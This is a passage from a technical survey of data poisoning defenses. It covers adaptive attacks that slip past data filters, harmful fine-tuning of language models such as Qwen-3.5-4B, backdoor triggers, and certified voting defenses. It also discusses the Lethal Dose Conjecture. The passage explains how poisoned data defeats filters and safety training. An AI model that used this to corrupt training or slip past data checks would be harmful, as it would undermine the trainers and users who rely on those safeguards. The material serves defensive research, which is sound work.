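Each filter removes a fixed share of the examples, starting with the highest-scoring. The existing attacks that were tested could not get past these filters. Three new attacks were then designed with the filters in mind, using poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, so ε was 2.9%. The error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. If the limit on error is 20%, the breakdown point is therefore at most 2.9% for both classifiers. Someone who had tested only the older attacks would have concluded that the filters could tolerate this much poison.

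The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. A real attacker may know less, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defense should hold up even against someone who knows this much. They also found that regularization, which limits how much one example can affect the model, can make the model more vulnerable, because it is then less able to fit the small poisoned share. Their filters run without human review, so a person might still notice some of the poison.

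*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack on language models that survived all eleven data-level defenses tested. Most of the tests used datasets in which every example was poisoned.

### A flat curve under a fixed attack

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, September 2026) compared defenses against harmful fine-tuning at four levels of contamination. The paper's own method uses 5,000 trusted examples instead of weighting the uploaded ones. It aims to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.1 on at least 95% of the trusted examples. If an ordinary training step would threaten this limit, the method corrects the step only as much as needed to prevent that.

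They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, a mixture of film reviews and harmful answers. The harmful scores were:

| Defense | 5% poisoned | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 43.7% | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| Booster | 46.4% | 49.3% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Lisa | 39.5% | 42.1% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 31.1% | 32.5% | 33.9% | 34.0% |

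SafeLoRA, an earlier method, edits the finished LoRA update to keep it close to directions associated with safety training. The model already scored 35.0% before fine-tuning, so every defense would count as broken from the start under the 10% limit used in the earlier comparison of Booster and Lisa. With a limit of 40%, Booster breaks down by 5% contamination and Lisa between 5% and 10%, while the last two defenses don't break down in this range.

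The comparison raises the amount of poison without changing its kind, so the last row doesn't establish a breakdown point above 50%. At every level, the harmful answers are a random sample from BeaverTails, which also supplied the trusted examples and the test questions. Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test an adaptive attack. The flat row shows that adding more of this poison does little extra harm, but a different kind might do much more harm at 5%. The same caution applies to the Bayesian Data Scheduler's low scores and GradSentry's results at 90% contamination.

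A flat curve can also mean that the model has learned little from the upload, whether harmful or useful. When the task was math problems, SafeLoRA again kept the harmful score at about 36% at every contamination level, but the model solved only 13–15% of the problems, fewer than the 17% it solved before fine-tuning. With the method of Entesari and Fazlyab, the model solved 38–40% at up to 25% contamination and 27% at 50%. If the trainer requires the model to solve at least 30% of the problems, this method breaks down between 25% and 50% contamination, even though its harmful score stays flat.

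Raising the share of poisoned data in a fixed attack can still reveal weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody only up to 25% contamination, where its harmful score on math problems stayed low. Entesari and Fazlyab tested it at 50%. On math problems, the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 20% after Antibody's safety training to 52% after fine-tuning, and that of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43% to 72%. The two studies used different models and scoring, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But if the limit on the harmful score is 50%, Antibody's breakdown point in both of Entesari and Fazlyab's setups is at most 50% contamination, and an attack designed against Antibody could lower it further.

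## Training methods with a proved tolerance

A proof can cover every attack if the training procedure limits how much any single example can change the result. The procedure doesn't need to identify which examples are poisoned, so an attacker gains nothing by making poisoned examples look clean. The drawback is that the procedure also limits the influence of clean examples.

### Splitting the data and voting

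Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a guarantee of this kind for any type of classifier. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example's content, and use it to assign the example to one of K parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let every model vote on each new input, and return the label with the most votes.

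Each added or removed example affects only one part, so it affects one model and can change at most one vote. An attacker who makes m additions or removals therefore changes at most m votes, even if a single poisoned example is enough to control a model. The hash assigns each example to a part regardless of the other examples. If the trainer instead dealt out the examples in order, one insertion at the start would shift all the others into different parts. Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the examples and the random seeds, so that a model changes only if its part does.

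Suppose 20 models cast 14 votes for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. Each model that switches from A to B reduces A's lead by two. After four switches A still leads by 10 to 8, and after five there is a tie, so A is certain to win against any attack with four changes. In general, the result survives m changes if the leading label's votes V₁ and the runner-up's votes V₂ satisfy

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2m + 1.

With 20 models, the largest possible lead is 20 votes, which guarantees a result against at most nine changes. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

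The trainer can compute this certificate from the poisoned dataset. If the lead is at least 2m + 1 and the attacker made at most m changes, the models would have given the same answer without the attack. Unlike SEVER's guarantee, the proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the clean data. It also covers triggered inputs, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, unless the trigger already fools models trained on clean data. As with robust aggregation, a trainer could also group the examples by contractor, so that m malicious contractors could change at most m votes.

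Levine and Feizi measured how many changes at least half of the test images could survive while still getting the correct label:

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy | Changes survived | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.02% |
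| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker changes only labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 0.78% |

Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes but leaves less data for each model. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts made the models so much worse that the certificates shrank. The method in the last row avoids this problem because all the models share features learned from the unlabeled images, which the attacker can't alter. Fine-tuning is similar because every model can start from the same pretrained one.

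### Certificates for generated text

Each token in generated text depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token is worth little if the attacker can change the first. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) adapts voting to this problem using two definitions. An answer is stable over L tokens if no attack with m changes can alter any of its first L tokens. It is valid if no such attack can make the models produce a specified harmful token or phrase.

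Suppose that 12 of 20 models begin their answer to a harmful question with "I", 6 with "Sorry" and 2 with "Sure". Changing three votes could tie "Sorry" with "I", so the first token is stable against only two changes. But both words probably begin a refusal, and an attacker would have to change five votes to tie "Sure" with "I". The answer therefore probably remains a refusal after up to four changes.

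They used DPO to train three small open models, of one to four billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. They split the data into 20 parts and trained a separate copy of each model on each part. The table gives the average certified length in tokens, as a range over the three models. The run-off adds a second round of voting between the two leading tokens.

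| Changes m | Stability, simple vote | Stability, run-off | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8–6.3 | 8.0–8.3 | 20.5–25.4 |
| 3 | 2.6–3.5 | 5.9–7.7 | 19.1–23.9 |
| 5 | 1.3–2.1 | 3.2–4.5 | 18.5–21.8 |
| 7 | 0.6–1.2 | 1.7–2.7 | 13.1–14.7 |
| 9 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.8–1.3 | 8.2–9.2 |

A simple vote guarantees less than one token on average against nine changes. The validity certificates are longer, but each rules out only one unsafe answer, which Ghitu and Wicker took from the dataset. The same harmful instructions worded differently would need a separate certificate.

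The paper also reports validity over 21 to 23 tokens at nine changes when the attacker has to succeed on many prompts with the same poison. This figure is doubtful. A corrupted model can change its vote on every prompt, so attacking more prompts shouldn't be much harder. The printed formula also lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation.

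The full HH-RLHF training set has about 160,800 pairs. If Ghitu and Wicker used all of it, the nine examples are 0.0056% of the data, or about one in 18,000. They don't state how many pairs they used, and each model trained for long enough to go through a twentieth of the full set about twice.

That limit depends on the number of models, so a larger dataset raises it only if the trainer also adds parts. If each part has p examples, the n/p models can tolerate up to about n/(2p) changes, or a share of 1/(2p) of the data. Ghitu and Wicker came close to this maximum in a test where models had to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100, and at least half of the test requests were certified against 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data. With parts of a fixed size, the number of tolerated changes grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas Souly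 and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough to compromise undefended training.

The 500 models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The test didn't include one model trained on all 50,000 examples for comparison, so it's unclear how much the splitting reduced accuracy. Running the models one after another on one GPU took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

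Voting also reduced the success of an attack that used far more poison than the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen subject. In the worst case for a single model, the attack success rate was 49%, and voting reduced it to 6%. The guarantee can't explain this improvement, because with this much poison every part contains hundreds of poisoned pairs. A large part of the reason may be that each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000.

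### Learning from comparisons alone

In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) train a single model but limit how much it can learn from the data. Their method, BBoxER, randomly changes a small set of parameters, compares the changed model with the best one so far on the whole dataset, and records only which did better. That result guides the next random change, and no gradients are computed. In this simplest version, b comparisons can lead to at most 2^b different final models.

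For the proof, they treat each comparison as a majority vote over s preferences, of which the attacker can alter up to m each time. They bound the probability that the attack changes the final model by

b(2m + 1) / √(2πs).

The hardest case is an evenly divided vote. The number of votes for one model then varies by chance with a standard deviation of √s/2, so if m is much smaller than √s, the margin is rarely small enough for m altered votes to change the result. Adding up this risk over all b comparisons gives the bound.

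The constant in the bound is too small by a factor of two. The proof uses 1/√(2πs) as the highest possible probability of any exact vote count. For s = 100 votes, each equally likely to go either way, this gives 4.0%, but the probability of a 50–50 result is 8.0%. Doubling the bound corrects the error without changing how the bound depends on s.

For a fixed number of comparisons, the tolerated m therefore grows like √s, and the tolerated share m/s shrinks like 1/√s. This is better than tolerating a constant count but worse than voting over parts of a fixed size. With 150 comparisons and an accepted risk of 5%, the corrected bound requires about 52 million preferences to cover one altered preference per comparison, and 2.5 billion to cover ten. Labiad and colleagues' main experiments used 7,473 school math problems and often 150 comparisons. With those values, even the original formula gives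 a probability above 200% for m = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The proof also assumes that the preferences are independent and that each one favors one of the two models. Independence is plausible if new users vote in every round, but less so if the method reuses one dataset, because earlier results on the same examples determine which models it compares next. Two similar models will both get most math problems right or both get them wrong, which leaves fewer than s informative votes. However, the bound counts any change in the final model as a failure. If the vote was nearly tied, the other model may have been just as good, so the method's practical tolerance could be much higher.

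Learning from comparisons is slow. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B improved accuracy on the math problems by 3.8 percentage points after two epochs and 7.9 after five. BBoxER improved it by 0.15 points after 150 comparisons and 3.9 after 1,200. At about 30 seconds per comparison on 16 A100 GPUs, 1,200 comparisons take ten hours. Increasing the number of comparisons from 150 to 1,200 also makes the bound eight times weaker.

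### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if even the most data-efficient learner needs k clean examples to get a particular case right, no defense can tolerate more than on the order of n/k poisoned examples in a dataset of n. They assumed an attacker who knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples.

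This has been proved for some simple problems. In one, the inputs fall into k categories that are already perfectly separated, and the learner only has to learn the label of each. It needs on the order of k examples before it is likely to have seen a given category. An attacker can relabel that whole category by altering about n/k of the n training examples. With 50,000 examples and 100 categories, that is about 500 examples.

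If the conjecture is true, partition and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, because splitting n examples into parts of about k gives n/k models. A trainer could then improve substantially on it only by learning from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Each model needed fewer original images, so the researchers could split the data into more parts at the same accuracy. This roughly doubled the certified tolerance on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of traffic signs.

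The general argument for the conjecture again uses two clean distributions that an attacker can make identical, here by altering a share δ of the data. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. When it needs far more, the conjecture is too pessimistic. Suppose 51% of the clean examples of an input have label A and 49% have label B. Identifying the more common label with 84% confidence takes about 2,500 examples, so for a dataset of a million such examples the conjecture predicts a tolerance on the order of n/k = 400. But A leads by about 20,000 examples, and the attacker has to relabel about 10,000 to remove that lead. The ratio of the actual tolerance to the predicted one grows without limit as the split approaches 50–50, so the conjecture can't hold for very noisy labels with any fixed constant.

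The conjecture also concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to degrade performance overall, since the same poison may not be able to affect many different inputs. For attacks on individual inputs, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a related lower bound on the error of any learner, including randomized ones, when the poisoned share is below 1/d, where d again measures how rich the class of candidate rules is.

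The proofs for the simplest problems cover only learners that would swap their answers if the training labels were swapped. This condition, like the symmetry behind the ceiling of one half, excludes a model that already refuses harmful questions. For those refusals k is effectively zero, so n/k does not limit how much poison a defense could withstand while preserving them. The limit is more relevant to the new task, which the model must learn from the untrusted data.
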